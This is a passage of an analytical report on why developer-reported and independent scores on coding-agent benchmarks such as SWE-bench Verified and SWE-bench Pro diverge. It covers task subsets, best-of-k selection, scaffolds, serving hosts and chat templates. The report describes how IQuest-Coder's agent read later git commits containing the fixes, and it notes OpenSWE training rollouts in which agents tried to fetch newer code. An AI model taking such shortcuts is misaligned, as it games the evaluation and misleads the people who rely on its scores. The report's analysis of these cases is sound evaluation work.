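Epoch AI's exclusions therefore explain little of the gaps between its scores and OpenAI's. If Epoch AI's 68% for GPT-5.1 and 74% for GPT-5.2 both cover 484 tasks, its scores on the full benchmark could be no higher than 69.0% and 74.8%. The missing tasks would explain at most 1.0 of the 8.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 0.8 of the 6.0 points for GPT-5.2.

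When two evaluators omit different tasks, their scores can differ slightly even if every attempt turns out the same. OpenAI's and Anthropic's subsets share 470 tasks. Consider an agent that solves 70% of those, all 7 tasks that only OpenAI could run, and none of the 19 that only Anthropic could run. It would score 70.4% on OpenAI's subset and 67.3% on Anthropic's. This is an extreme case, and anyone with both companies' task-by-task results could avoid the difference by counting only the shared tasks.

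The two companies also treated broken tasks differently. OpenAI dropped them from the denominator, whereas Anthropic counted its 11 as failures in the standard score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to match the official leaderboard. This lowered Claude's score from 63.7% on 489 tasks to 62.3% on all 500, which is 7.7 points above GPT-4.1's 54.6%. The lead would have been 10.2 points if both companies had counted broken tasks as failures, and 9.1 if both had dropped them. Dropping them is the better way to estimate what a model can do, because a task that rejects the correct solution tests the evaluator's machines rather than the model. An evaluator who drops tasks should state how many remain wherever the score appears.

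These bounds are useful only when few tasks are missing. To save money, some evaluators run a small random sample, such as the 50 tasks in Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, and have to assume the sample is typical. Verdent, which makes a coding agent, reports in its blog post *Claude Sonnet 5* that the agent scored 82% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 random tasks and 76.1% on all 500. The bounds on the first score run from 16.4% to 96.4%. The standard error of that score is about 4 points, so luck in the choice of tasks could explain most of the 5.9-point difference. The two runs may also have used different settings, since Verdent labels the first "Thinking ON" and the second "production".

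A few missing tasks matter more now that the best scores are close to 100%. On 1 September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's SWE-bench page scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark. The gap between first and third is equivalent to four of the 500 tasks. On the machines OpenAI used in 2025, a perfect agent could have scored only 95.4% if OpenAI had counted the 23 broken tasks as failures.

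### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two scores

Anthropic reported two SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its release announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), and claimed the best result yet on the benchmark. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red* reprints the announcement with the appendix that explains the two scores.

For the standard score, the model worked through each task in a single session. It had a bash tool, a tool for editing files by replacing text, and a "planning tool" for writing down its thoughts. With this setup, it scored 63.7% on 489 tasks, or 62.3% with the 11 broken tasks counted as failures.

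The "high compute" score was 70.3% on the same 489 tasks. Anthropic used the same scaffold but added a selection procedure:

1. The agent makes several separate attempts at the task in parallel. Anthropic does not say how many.
2. The system runs the tests that already exist in the project and discards any attempt that breaks them.
3. A scoring model ranks the attempts that remain, and the system submits the one with the highest rank.

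The hidden tests then grade that one submission. Anthropic says it used no information from the hidden tests to choose it, so this is best-of-k selection, not pass@k.

The second step can remove only some of the bad attempts. The existing tests check whether the software's old features still work, and they passed while the bug was present, so an edit that leaves the bug in place but breaks nothing else will usually pass too. The scoring model then has to identify such an edit as wrong without the tests that would prove it.

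Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic on other ways to choose among parallel attempts. These include majority voting, where the system submits the most common answer, and asking a second copy of Claude to check the work. Voting suits maths problems, where correct attempts all reach the same answer, but it is harder to apply to code because two good fixes for the same bug may share few lines.

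Anthropic's standard score of 62.3% is out of 500 tasks, while its high-compute score of 70.3% is out of 489. Changing the denominator accounts for 1.4 points of the 8.0-point difference, and repeated attempts and selection account for the other 6.6. Readers can separate these effects only because Anthropic also published the standard score for the 489 tasks.

An outside evaluator who gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet one attempt per task in Anthropic's own scaffold should therefore expect a score of about 62%. The gap between that and the 70.3% is about as large as the one between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5.1. It would appear even though Anthropic and the evaluator had used the same model and scaffold and neither had made a mistake.

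### What each way of counting measures

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. It solves four tasks every time, three tasks twice, and one task once, and it never solves the other two. A selection rule then picks one attempt per task. It picks a correct attempt for each of the three tasks solved twice, but an incorrect one for the task solved once.

| Tasks | Correct attempts, out of 4 | Tasks solved on an average run | Solved at least once | Solved by the selected attempt |
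|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **57.5%** | **80%** | **70%** |

Pass@1, averaged over the four runs, is 57.5%. An evaluator who ran the agent only once might see it solve five or six tasks and report 50% or 60%. Averaging more runs brings the result closer to the agent's true pass@1 without inflating the score. Pass@4 is 80%, and best-of-4 selection gives 70%. Picking attempts at random would average 57.5%, so the selection rule adds 12.5 of the 22.5 points between pass@1 and pass@4.

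All of the gain comes from the four tasks the agent solves on some attempts and not on others. If an agent has a probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Four attempts raise a 50% chance to about 94% and a 10% chance to about 34%, but do not help on a task the agent cannot solve.

Real agents gain less from repeated attempts than this formula gives if the average success rate is applied to every task. Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%. If it had that chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be over 99%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 76.2%, so the model must have solved most tasks either nearly every time or hardly ever.

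Four of the developer-reported scores are most likely averages over several runs, which makes them reasonable estimates of pass@1. A single run solves a whole number of tasks. On 477 tasks, solving 260 gives 54.5% and solving 261 gives 54.7%, so GPT-4.1's 54.6% cannot come from one run. The same is true of o3's 69.1% and GPT-5's 74.9% on 477 tasks, and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 63.7% on 489. Best-of-k selection cannot explain these scores either, because it also submits one attempt per task and gives a whole number of solved tasks.

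### Choosing without the answers

How much a developer gains from extra attempts depends heavily on the rule for selecting among them. A system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab wrote 10 candidate edits and a set of tests for each task. It ran the candidates against these tests, kept the three that passed the most, and had the model do another round of work to choose among them. At least one candidate was correct on 69.8% of tasks, which was the highest score any selection rule could have achieved with those candidates.

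More attempts can make the result worse. Trae's developers, who make a coding product, found that one selection method did worse with 8 or 9 attempts than with 3 or 4. Adding attempts can only raise pass@k, but it also gives a weak selection rule more wrong answers that look right. In response, they built a more elaborate selector, in which a separate agent filters the candidates first.

Extra attempts also cost more. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports 65.4% for an agent that used OpenAI's o1 to choose among Claude's attempts. The company also tried majority voting, but decided not to pursue such methods further because they cost too much for everyday use. The standard score measures the performance a customer gets by running Claude once per bug, while the high-compute score is relevant to a customer who will pay for many attempts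 and has a selector as good as Anthropic's.

Verdent argues that pass@3 is close to how programmers work, since they look at a failed result, undo it and try again. This is fair when the programmer can recognise a failure. But programmers usually don't have the hidden tests, so they may accept an edit that looks right but would fail them. Using pass@3 to represent their work assumes that they never make this mistake. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Verdent's agent had a pass@1 of 76.1% and a pass@3 of 81.2%, so this assumption raises the score by at most 5.1 points.

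Anthropic continued to report both kinds of score for later models. Verdent lists Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 77.2% in the standard setup and 82.0% with parallel compute. The 4.8-point gain was smaller than the 6.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the newer model had fewer failures left to fix. The procedure removed about 21% of them, compared with about 18% for the older model. If Anthropic's method was similar both times, selecting among attempts remained about as effective at removing failures.

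### Scores that lost their footnotes

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi use the term "silent subsetting" for reporting a partial evaluation as if it covered the whole benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the number of tasks and named the missing ones when they announced their models, so their announcements did not do this. People who repeated the scores elsewhere, sometimes at the same companies, left out these details.

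Anthropic put the 70.3% at the top of its product page *The best AI for developers* and claimed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on SWE-bench Verified. The page mentioned neither the repeated attempts nor the 489 tasks. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly described the 70.3% as an average over 16 trials. An average would have stayed near 63.7%, because averaging doesn't select the better attempts.

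The DeepLearning.AI article compared Claude's 70.3% with 49.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a lead of 21.0 points. With Claude's single-attempt score on the same 489 tasks, the lead is 14.4 points, so nearly a third of the original lead came from the extra attempts. The article also gave 49.2% for DeepSeek's R1. According to Anthropic's appendix, evaluations of R1 used Agentless, a scaffold that can generate 40 candidates and reject those that break existing tests. R1's score may therefore depend on repeated attempts too.

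When two models have similar scores, their ranking can depend on which score is listed for each. OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1% on 477 tasks. A table that lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 70.3% puts Claude 1.2 points ahead, while one that lists it at 63.7% puts o3 ahead by 5.4 points. The omitted tasks could not overturn that 5.4-point lead. Even if o3 had failed all of its omitted tasks and Claude had solved all of its own, o3 would still lead by 65.9% to 64.5%.

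Omitted tasks alone can do the same when two scores are nearly equal. DeepLearning.AI reported in *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* that GPT-5, at 74.9%, outperformed Claude Opus 4.1, at 74.5%. Claude Opus 4.1 came out after Anthropic's first tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its score probably covers all 500 tasks. To stay ahead on the full set, GPT-5 would have needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 tasks OpenAI left out. GPT-5's later score of 72.8% suggests that it did not, though a difference this small is within the noise.

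OpenAI used the 477-task figure again in a 2026 post explaining why it had stopped using the benchmark. The post, which was partly about how slow progress had become, described a recent rise from 74.9% to 80.9%, or 6.0 points. If the 80.9% covers all 500 tasks, the comparable figure for GPT-5 is 72.8% and the rise is 8.1 points, so the post understated progress by about a quarter.

The official leaderboard doesn't separate these methods either. The SWE-bench team says its Verified leaderboard includes everything from simple agent loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* avoids this problem by excluding high-compute results from its timeline of Anthropic's scores. The timeline ends in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 at 81.42%, about 4 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5's standard score. If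 it had used Sonnet 4.5's high-compute score of 82.0%, Opus 4.6 would have appeared slightly worse than the older, smaller model.

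## Open-weight models checked from outside: IQuest-Coder, OpenSWE and MiniMax M2

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on their own servers. An outsider who gets a lower score for GPT-5.1 has to trust that OpenAI served the same model it tested. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and a few also publish their rollouts. Anyone with enough hardware can then run exactly the same model, which removes that doubt, but most other causes of a gap remain. Outside testing also adds a new cause, because someone other than the developer has to run the software that turns the weights into answers.

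### IQuest-Coder's corrected score

On 1 January 2026, IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant, released the IQuest-Coder-V1 family of open-weight coding models. IQuestLab claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for a model with 40 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics chip. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 as the best score of any rival, so the claim would have put IQuestLab's model ahead of every leading commercial system.

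IQuestLab had published the rollouts as well as the weights. Within days, people in a public thread on X found that the agent had read later commits in a project's git history that contained the fix. *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a review of the model published on 4 January, attributes this to outdated environment images in which those commits were still readable. IQuestLab reran the benchmark in the official SWE-bench environment and lowered its score to 76.2%.

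Epoch AI had warned of this weakness when it published its own container images, and it now deletes the later history. Members of the SWE-bench team responded to the discovery by saying that they had fixed the fault and that evaluators should use the current code and images. A clean environment was therefore available by the first days of January at the latest, and probably before IQuestLab's first run, since the review calls the images in that run outdated.

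The hidden tests could not have caught the problem, because they check only whether the edited code works, and a copied fix works as well as an original one. People found the cause by reading the rollouts, without running the model. An independent rerun would have been less informative. Someone who ran the model in clean images and got 76% would have seen a 5-point gap with several possible explanations, including the scaffold, the settings and luck.

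The size of the effect is less certain than its cause. On 500 tasks, the drop from 81.4% to 76.2% is a net loss of 26 solved tasks, from 407 to 381. The number of tasks on which the agent read the fix may be different, since it may have looked up some fixes that it could have worked out anyway. Ordinary variation between runs also contributed to the drop. If both scores came from single runs, and the model varies as much as those that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the leak raised the score by somewhere between 1 and 9 percentage points. Counting the affected rollouts would give a better estimate.

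The developer clearly made an error, but probably an innocent one, since a company that wanted to hide the shortcut would hardly have published the evidence. At the corrected score of 76.2%, IQuestLab's model ties with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and trails four other commercial models in Yang and colleagues' table, but it still leads all the open-weight models there.

The corrected score is still developer-reported, and Yang and colleagues give it for only one version of the model. That version, 40B-Loop-Instruct, passes its input through the same layers twice and scored 76.2%, while the ordinary 40B-Instruct scored 70.4%. The review lists 76.2% for "IQuest-Coder-V1-40B" without specifying the version, and its installation example loads the ordinary one. Someone who followed that example and repeated IQuestLab's evaluation exactly should expect a score about 5.8 points below the advertised one,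 a larger gap than the leak caused.

The developer's table may contain an error. Yang and colleagues list identical scores for Loop-Instruct and Loop-Thinking on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, though their scores differ widely on both versions of Terminal-Bench. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match to the decimal on three benchmarks, so someone probably copied the values from one row to the other.

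### OpenSWE-32B: 62.4% or 44.0%

For OpenSWE-32B, the gap between the developer's score and an outsider's is more than three times as large, and no one has yet established its cause. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *daVinci-Env* how they built 45,320 practice environments from GitHub projects and had a stronger model, GLM-4.7, attempt each task four times. They kept successful attempts only from tasks that GLM-4.7 solved once or twice, which removed the trivial and impossible tasks. They then trained smaller models on these attempts, and report that the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

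The outside score for OpenSWE-32B comes from the OpenThoughts-Agent project, which also trains open models. For *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) downloaded the public weights and tried to repeat the evaluation. They measured 44.0%, 18.4 points below the developer-reported score.

| | OpenSWE team | OpenThoughts-Agent team |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 62.4% | 44.0% |
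| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Context window (the most text the model can take in at once) | 128K tokens | 128K tokens |
| Step limit | 300 | 300 |
| Scaffold | SWE-agent | SWE-agent, with a configuration sent by the OpenSWE team |
| Tasks | 500 | 100 |
| Runs averaged | 2 | 3 |
| Evaluation software | Not public when the outsiders ran their test | Their own |

This comes close to a same-settings rerun, the only kind that can show an error in a reported score, but it falls short in the last rows of the table. Fu and colleagues had released their data and the software that builds the environments, but not the scaffold or the evaluation harness, so Raoof and colleagues could not guarantee that every internal detail matched. When Raoof and colleagues published, they had no score on the full 500 tasks and were still investigating. They left OpenSWE-32B out of their main comparison and marked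 its appendix results as not fully reproduced.

### Testing the smaller sample as an explanation

Raoof and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the scores being calculated over different numbers of tasks. At a true score of 62.4%, the standard error on 100 tasks is √(0.624 × 0.376/100), or about 4.8 points, and the gap is 3.8 times that. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand samples.

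The simple formula overstates the uncertainty because the 100 tasks come from the same 500 that the OpenSWE team used. Multiplying the standard error by √((500 − 100)/(500 − 1)) corrects for this and lowers it to about 4.3 points. Raoof and colleagues also gave each software project its proportional share of the sample, which should make the sample more representative.

If both scores were right, OpenSWE-32B would have to solve 44% of these 100 tasks and 67% of the other 400. The sample would need to be much harder than the rest of the benchmark, at least for this model. Raoof and colleagues ran other models on both sets, so it is possible to check:

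| Model | Developers' score, as listed by Fu and colleagues | Raoof and colleagues, 500 tasks | Raoof and colleagues, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| daVinci-Dev-32B | 56.1% | 54.5% | 55.3% |
| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4% | no result | 44.0% |

The 100 tasks are about as hard as the full set for all three comparison models. Raoof and colleagues list scores on both sets for 17 models of roughly this size besides OpenSWE, and the two scores never differ by more than 5 points, with an average difference of less than half a point. If OpenSWE-32B followed the same pattern, it would score at most about 49% on all 500 tasks in the outsiders' setup, leaving at least 13 points of the gap.

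The table also helps check Raoof and colleagues' own testing. Their scores were within 2 points of the developers' for three models of this size, two of them run in SWE-agent. The result for daVinci-Dev-32B is especially relevant because that model shares a base model and several developers with OpenSWE-32B. A general fault in how they run SWE-agent should have lowered its score too.

Raoof and colleagues came less close to published scores for much larger models. They got 40.2% for Qwen3-Coder-480B and 63.9% for GLM-4.7, while Yang and colleagues list the same models at 67.0% and 73.8%. These gaps have several possible causes, because Raoof and colleagues ran versions with weights compressed to 8-bit numbers and used outside hosts for some large models. A low score from this team is therefore not conclusive evidence about a model. But OpenSWE-32B is much more like the models whose scores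 they reproduced than like these two.

### What could account for the rest

The name OpenSWE-32B may refer to more than one set of weights. Fu and colleagues report scores of 62.4% in SWE-agent and 59.8% in OpenHands. Their training curves reach the first score after about 484 steps and the second after 544, which suggests that they trained a separate model for each scaffold. If the public weights are the OpenHands version, the outside testers used tools the model had not been trained on, which could explain the gap. However, the OpenSWE team sent a SWE-agent configuration to go with the weights, which would be odd if they had released the OpenHands version.

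The software that serves the model is another possible cause. It follows rules called a chat template to combine the instructions, earlier replies and tool results, with markers between them, into the single stream of text that the model reads. If the template differs from the one used in training, the model may misread where a message ends or write its tool calls in a form that the scaffold doesn't recognise.

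OpenSWE-32B's results on other benchmarks suggest that something of this kind may have gone wrong. On a test of calling functions in the correct format, Raoof and colleagues measured 0.5% for OpenSWE-32B and 64.8% for daVinci-Dev-32B. OpenSWE-32B also scored zero on two other agent benchmarks. The template could be the cause, but so could the training, because a model trained only on software repair may not handle other tools well. Fu and colleagues found that the model had improved on mathematics and general knowledge questions, but those tests don't require tool calls, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

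Time limits are worth checking too. Raoof and colleagues point out that a task that takes ten minutes for a small model generating 150 tokens a second may take an hour for a larger one generating 30, even with the same number of steps. They therefore multiply each task's standard time limit by 2 for 8-billion-parameter models and by 16 for 32-billion-parameter ones, up to a maximum of two hours. At 30 tokens a second, a model can write 216,000 tokens in two hours, or 720 per step over 300 steps, with no time left for running commands or rereading the conversation. An agent that needed most of its 300 steps could run out of time first, in which case matching the step limit would not have given it the same opportunity.

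The fault could also lie in the original evaluation. Fu and colleagues describe their setup in one sentence, which gives the benchmark, scaffolds, temperature, context, step limit and number of runs. If the agent could read git history, as in the IQuest-Coder case, that would raise the original score but might not raise the outsiders' score. There is no evidence that this happened, and reading the evaluation rollouts would be the direct way to rule it out. The OpenSWE team evidently knew of this kind of risk, since it removed training rollouts in which the agent had tried to pull in newer code from a project's online repository.

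The sample alone almost certainly cannot explain the gap, but neither team has been shown to have made an error. Neither 62.4% nor 44.0% is reliable enough yet to rank OpenSWE-32B against other models. Raoof and colleagues took roughly this position when they excluded the model from their main table, but their appendix includes the unreproduced 62.4% in the model's seven-benchmark average of 11.3%. With 44.0% instead, the average would be 8.7%.

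### Running every rival in two scaffolds

Raoof and colleagues had an interest in the results because they were comparing other teams' models with their own. To reduce the risk of treating rivals unfairly, they ran each rival model both in Terminus-2, the scaffold for terminal tasks that they used for their own model, and in the scaffold its developers preferred, with the matching serving setup. They ran each combination three times and kept the higher of the two averages for each benchmark.

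The rule matters for models such as SERA-32B, whose developers used SWE-agent both to generate its training data and to evaluate it. SERA-32B's best scores were 49.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the OpenThoughts-Agent team's model scored 54.0% and 26.2%. SERA-32B scored 9.7% with its own version of SWE-agent, so the scaffold used for its training data helped it even on terminal tasks, for which Terminus-2 might seem the natural choice.

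Keeping the better of two noisy scores slightly favors the rivals. If two scaffolds are equally good and each mean score has a standard error of σ, the higher score will exceed the true one by about 0.56σ on average. For SERA-32B on SWE-bench Verified, σ is 0.7 points, so the expected inflation is 0.4 points. The OpenThoughts-Agent model had no second scaffold to choose from, so its 4.6-point lead is a little more convincing.

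This is a reasonable compromise between a standardised scaffold and the best product built around each model, though it doubles the number of runs. One model's scores on different benchmarks may come from different scaffolds, so a user who picks one scaffold may not get all of those scores. It also doesn't help if the evaluator serves the model badly in both scaffolds.

### MiniMax M2 and the format of the conversation

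The interface an agent uses to call a model can affect scores as much as the scaffold does. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model M2, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard chat format.

On tau-bench, an agent handles a customer's request while following a company's rules. A second language model plays the customer. The agent must talk to the customer, look up records and make changes, often over many turns.

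Epoch AI doesn't explain why the interface makes such a difference, but the most likely cause is that the standard format loses the model's earlier reasoning. A reasoning model generates reasoning before each action, but on the next turn it receives only what the scaffold sends back. The standard chat format has fields for messages, tool calls and tool results but no universally agreed field for reasoning, so a scaffold may save the action and discard the reasoning behind it.

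Suppose a customer wants to exchange two items, and the agent works out that the rules allow only one exchange per order. It decides to ask the customer which item matters more, but first looks up the order. If the scaffold discards the reasoning, the model's next call includes the customer's request and the order record, but not the rule it had found or the question it planned to ask. The model may work these out again, or it may break the rule. An interface that returns the earlier reasoning avoids this.

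If that is the cause, the loss should be smaller on coding tasks, where the agent can still see the edited files and test output after its reasoning is removed. In a conversation, much of the plan may exist only in the reasoning. Because the weights are public, anyone could test this by running M2 twice with the same serving software and simulated customer, passing the earlier reasoning back to the model in one run and removing it in the other. A difference near 23 points would confirm both the cause and MiniMax's figure.

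An outsider who used the standard format would not have made an obvious mistake, since nearly every host supports it and it lets one program test many models. But the low score would still be a poor measure of M2 used as MiniMax intended. Because the error would lie in the outsider's setup, the score would not show that MiniMax had exaggerated. MiniMax could prevent the error by documenting clearly what each request must contain. Many customers also connect through the standard format, so they would not always get the higher score.

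### The same weights from different hosts

Many outsiders pay a hosting company to run open-weight models for them. Epoch AI tested five open models on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and changed only the host. It averaged four runs for each pairing of model and host, and found that every model's score differed between hosts, though the size of the differences varied.

Some of these differences came from request errors rather than the quality of the answers. Hosts limit how many requests a customer may send in a given time and return an error above that limit. Epoch AI met such errors especially often with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted an error as a wrong answer, which substantially lowered the scores for those hosts. It chose this method deliberately for an experiment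 about hosts; for its published benchmark results, it normally makes sure no errors remain before reporting a score.

Epoch AI also found hosts that returned empty answers or had output limits too low for the test. The open model gpt-oss-120B, for example, needed more than 32,000 tokens to answer some questions properly, so Epoch AI dropped hosts that could not provide that many. A less careful evaluator might have recorded the unfinished answers as failures of reasoning.

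Rare faults can lower an agent's score considerably because an agent makes many calls. Suppose 1% of calls fail and a single failure ends the attempt. An agent that makes 50 calls would finish only 0.99^50, or about 61%, of its attempts. A model that would otherwise solve 75% of the tasks would score about 45%, a loss of 30 points. The same fault would lower its score on a multiple-choice test by less than 1 point. Most scaffolds retry failed calls, which greatly reduces the loss, but a cut-off answer may not look like an error and so may never trigger a retry.

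Epoch AI extended its test to an agent benchmark by running GLM-4.6 on the retail part of tau-bench through different hosts. In each run, GLM-4.6 played both the agent and the customer through the same host. This resembles an evaluator buying everything from one company, but it makes the cause of a failure harder to identify. If the customer's message breaks off before giving an order number, the agent may fail even though its own replies were fine.

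Hosts served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than Qwen3, an older and more established model. Epoch AI says that new models often arrive with serving bugs, which hosts fix over time. Independent evaluators are under pressure to test new models quickly, so their first scores are the most likely to be too low. Rerunning the same weights on the same benchmark later may close part of the gap.

The causes are often internal to the host's system, where an evaluator who rents access usually can't see them. Hosts run the weights with different programs, sometimes privately modified, and may use an outdated chat template. Even how a host splits a model across several graphics chips has a small but measurable effect.

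The developer's own service is the obvious reference, but Epoch AI says it often has weaker data-security guarantees than third-party hosts. Evaluators with secret test questions may therefore avoid the developer's service. As a result, private benchmarks, which offer the best protection against contamination, may expose a model to more serving faults.

Evaluators of open models therefore often try several hosts until they can reproduce a known score. This is sensible, but it makes the result less independent. If an evaluator rejects every host that falls short of the developer's score, the score from the remaining host will tend to match the developer's, even when the developer's is too high. It is safer to choose the host on one benchmark and measure the model on another. For example, an evaluator could choose a host that reproduces the known score on GPQA-Diamond, then run SWE-bench Verified.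 The match on GPQA-Diamond would show that the host can serve the model competently, but not that tool calls work, so the evaluator would still need a short agent test on separate tasks.

### What open weights and published rollouts can settle

Anyone who keeps a copy of a model's open weights can repeat an evaluation without the developer's permission. They can also change one thing at a time, as in the proposed test of MiniMax's claim. With a closed model, the company may withdraw the version being tested or change how its interface handles reasoning before anyone finishes checking. But the weights don't specify the scaffold, chat template or environment images. An outsider's score can therefore be far from the developer's even when the outsider has the weights and much of the configuration, as with OpenSWE-32B.

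The OpenSWE team could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing its rollouts on the 100 tasks that Raoof and colleagues ran. If the original runs also solved about 44 of those tasks, the choice of tasks would explain the gap. If they solved about 62, investigators could take the tasks that only the OpenSWE team's runs solved and look for the first important difference between the two teams' attempts. A malformed tool call would suggest a serving or scaffold problem, and an attempt that stopped in the middle would suggest a time limit. The rollouts would also show whether an original run had copied a later fix. This comparison would cost much less than another 500-task run and reveal more about the cause.

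Rollouts are less useful for detecting contamination. An agent that immediately opens the right file and writes the correct fix may have reasoned well or may remember the fix from training, and its rollout can look the same either way. IQuestLab trained its models on the commit histories of software projects, which could have included benchmark solutions. Yang and colleagues say they removed overlaps with common benchmarks from the training data, but outsiders can't verify that from the weights or rollouts. They would need the training data, or new tasks written after training ended.

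Published rollouts also don't show how many other runs the developer made. A team could run a benchmark five times and release the complete record of only the best run, and every attempt in it would be genuine. Outsiders with the weights can detect this by running the model several times and checking whether the published score is unusually high. But they need to know the original setup well enough to repeat it, which was a problem in the attempt to reproduce OpenSWE-32B's score.

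## SWE-bench Pro: laboratories' scores and standardised runs

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI, which built it, also runs other companies' models on it, so several models have both a developer-reported score and a score from Scale. The two scores nearly match for some models and differ by more than 25 points for one. Scale's score is higher for two others.

### What Scale tests

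The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Another 276 tasks come from 18 proprietary startup codebases, and Scale holds back the remaining 858 for its own use. The programmers' original solutions changed 107 lines across four files on average.

SWE-bench Pro uses hidden tests to grade the agent's work, as SWE-bench Verified does, but it gives the agent a fuller description of each task. Real issues often leave out details that the tests check, so Scale had people write a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, sometimes with the names of the functions to create. An independent evaluator who left the requirements out of the prompt would be running a harder test, even with the same tasks and grader.

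The public projects carry licences such as the GPL, which Scale hopes will deter companies from training on the code. The private set offers better protection, but laboratories can't run it themselves, so there are no developer-reported scores to compare with independent ones. In Scale's first runs, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set and 14.9% on the private one, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. The private tasks may be harder, so these drops do not measure memorisation. All scores below are for the public set.

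### Seven models with two scores

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 come from its *Introducing GPT-5.4*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that runs its own tests, lists Anthropic's figures in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The other three developer figures are less reliable because they come from an aggregator page, AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Scale's scores come from its leaderboard as of October 2026.

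| Model | Developer | Scale | Developer minus Scale, in points | Scale's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 52.4% (from AI Stats) | 55.0% | −2.6 | mini-SWE-agent |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 59.1% | −1.4 | mini-SWE-agent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% (from CAIS) | 51.9% | 1.5 | mini-SWE-agent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% (from CAIS) | 45.9% | 5.7 | SWE-agent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% (from AI Stats) | 46.1% | 8.1 | mini-SWE-agent |
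| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.4% (from AI Stats) | 41.0% | 15.4 | SWE-agent |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.6% | 29.9% | 25.7 | SWE-agent |

If these models' scores vary between runs about as much as those of the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, chance could account for the first three gaps but is a poor explanation for the other four.

Web pages often make the gap look larger and more uniform by comparing different models. For example, systems-analysis.ru's *SWE-bench Pro* contrasts scores of 70% to 80% in vendors' own scaffolds with a top score of about 59% on Scale's leaderboard. The 59% belongs to GPT-5.4, for which OpenAI reported 57.7%, so OpenAI's setup shows no advantage for that model. None of the developers' figures in the table reaches 60%, so the scores of 70% to 80% must belong to other models.

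Scale ran GPT-5.4 at xhigh reasoning effort, and CAIS lists OpenAI's figure at the same setting, so effort should not explain the difference between those two scores. For the first Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes giving the model a bash tool and a tool for viewing and editing files, while Scale gave it only bash. Meta's document also describes its score as an average over four attempts per task. AI Stats labels Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.5 as an average of five attempts and Google's for Gemini 3.1 Pro as a single attempt, so best-of-k selection is unlikely to explain those gaps.

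Muse Spark's successor, Muse Spark 1.1, leads Scale's leaderboard with 61.5%, but it is missing from the table because it has only one score. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* takes that score from Scale's leaderboard and compares it with rival companies' self-reported scores. This probably puts Meta at a disadvantage, since Muse Spark 1.1 is 15.4 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Scale's leaderboard but only 7.3 points ahead of the 54.2% that AI Stats lists as Google's own figure.

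Scale is also not a fully independent evaluator of Meta's models. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer. There is no sign that the deal affected the scores, and the 2.6-point difference for the first Muse Spark is within the noise. Still, a run by someone without a financial tie to Meta would be better evidence for Muse Spark 1.1's first place.

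### One evaluator, three scores for GPT-5

Scale has changed its setup more than once, and the changes moved scores by more than most of the gaps in the table. Its first published runs used SWE-agent with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task, according to the code repository, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. Scale acknowledges in the repository's notes that these limits held the models back. GPT-5 scored 23.3%, the best result at the time.

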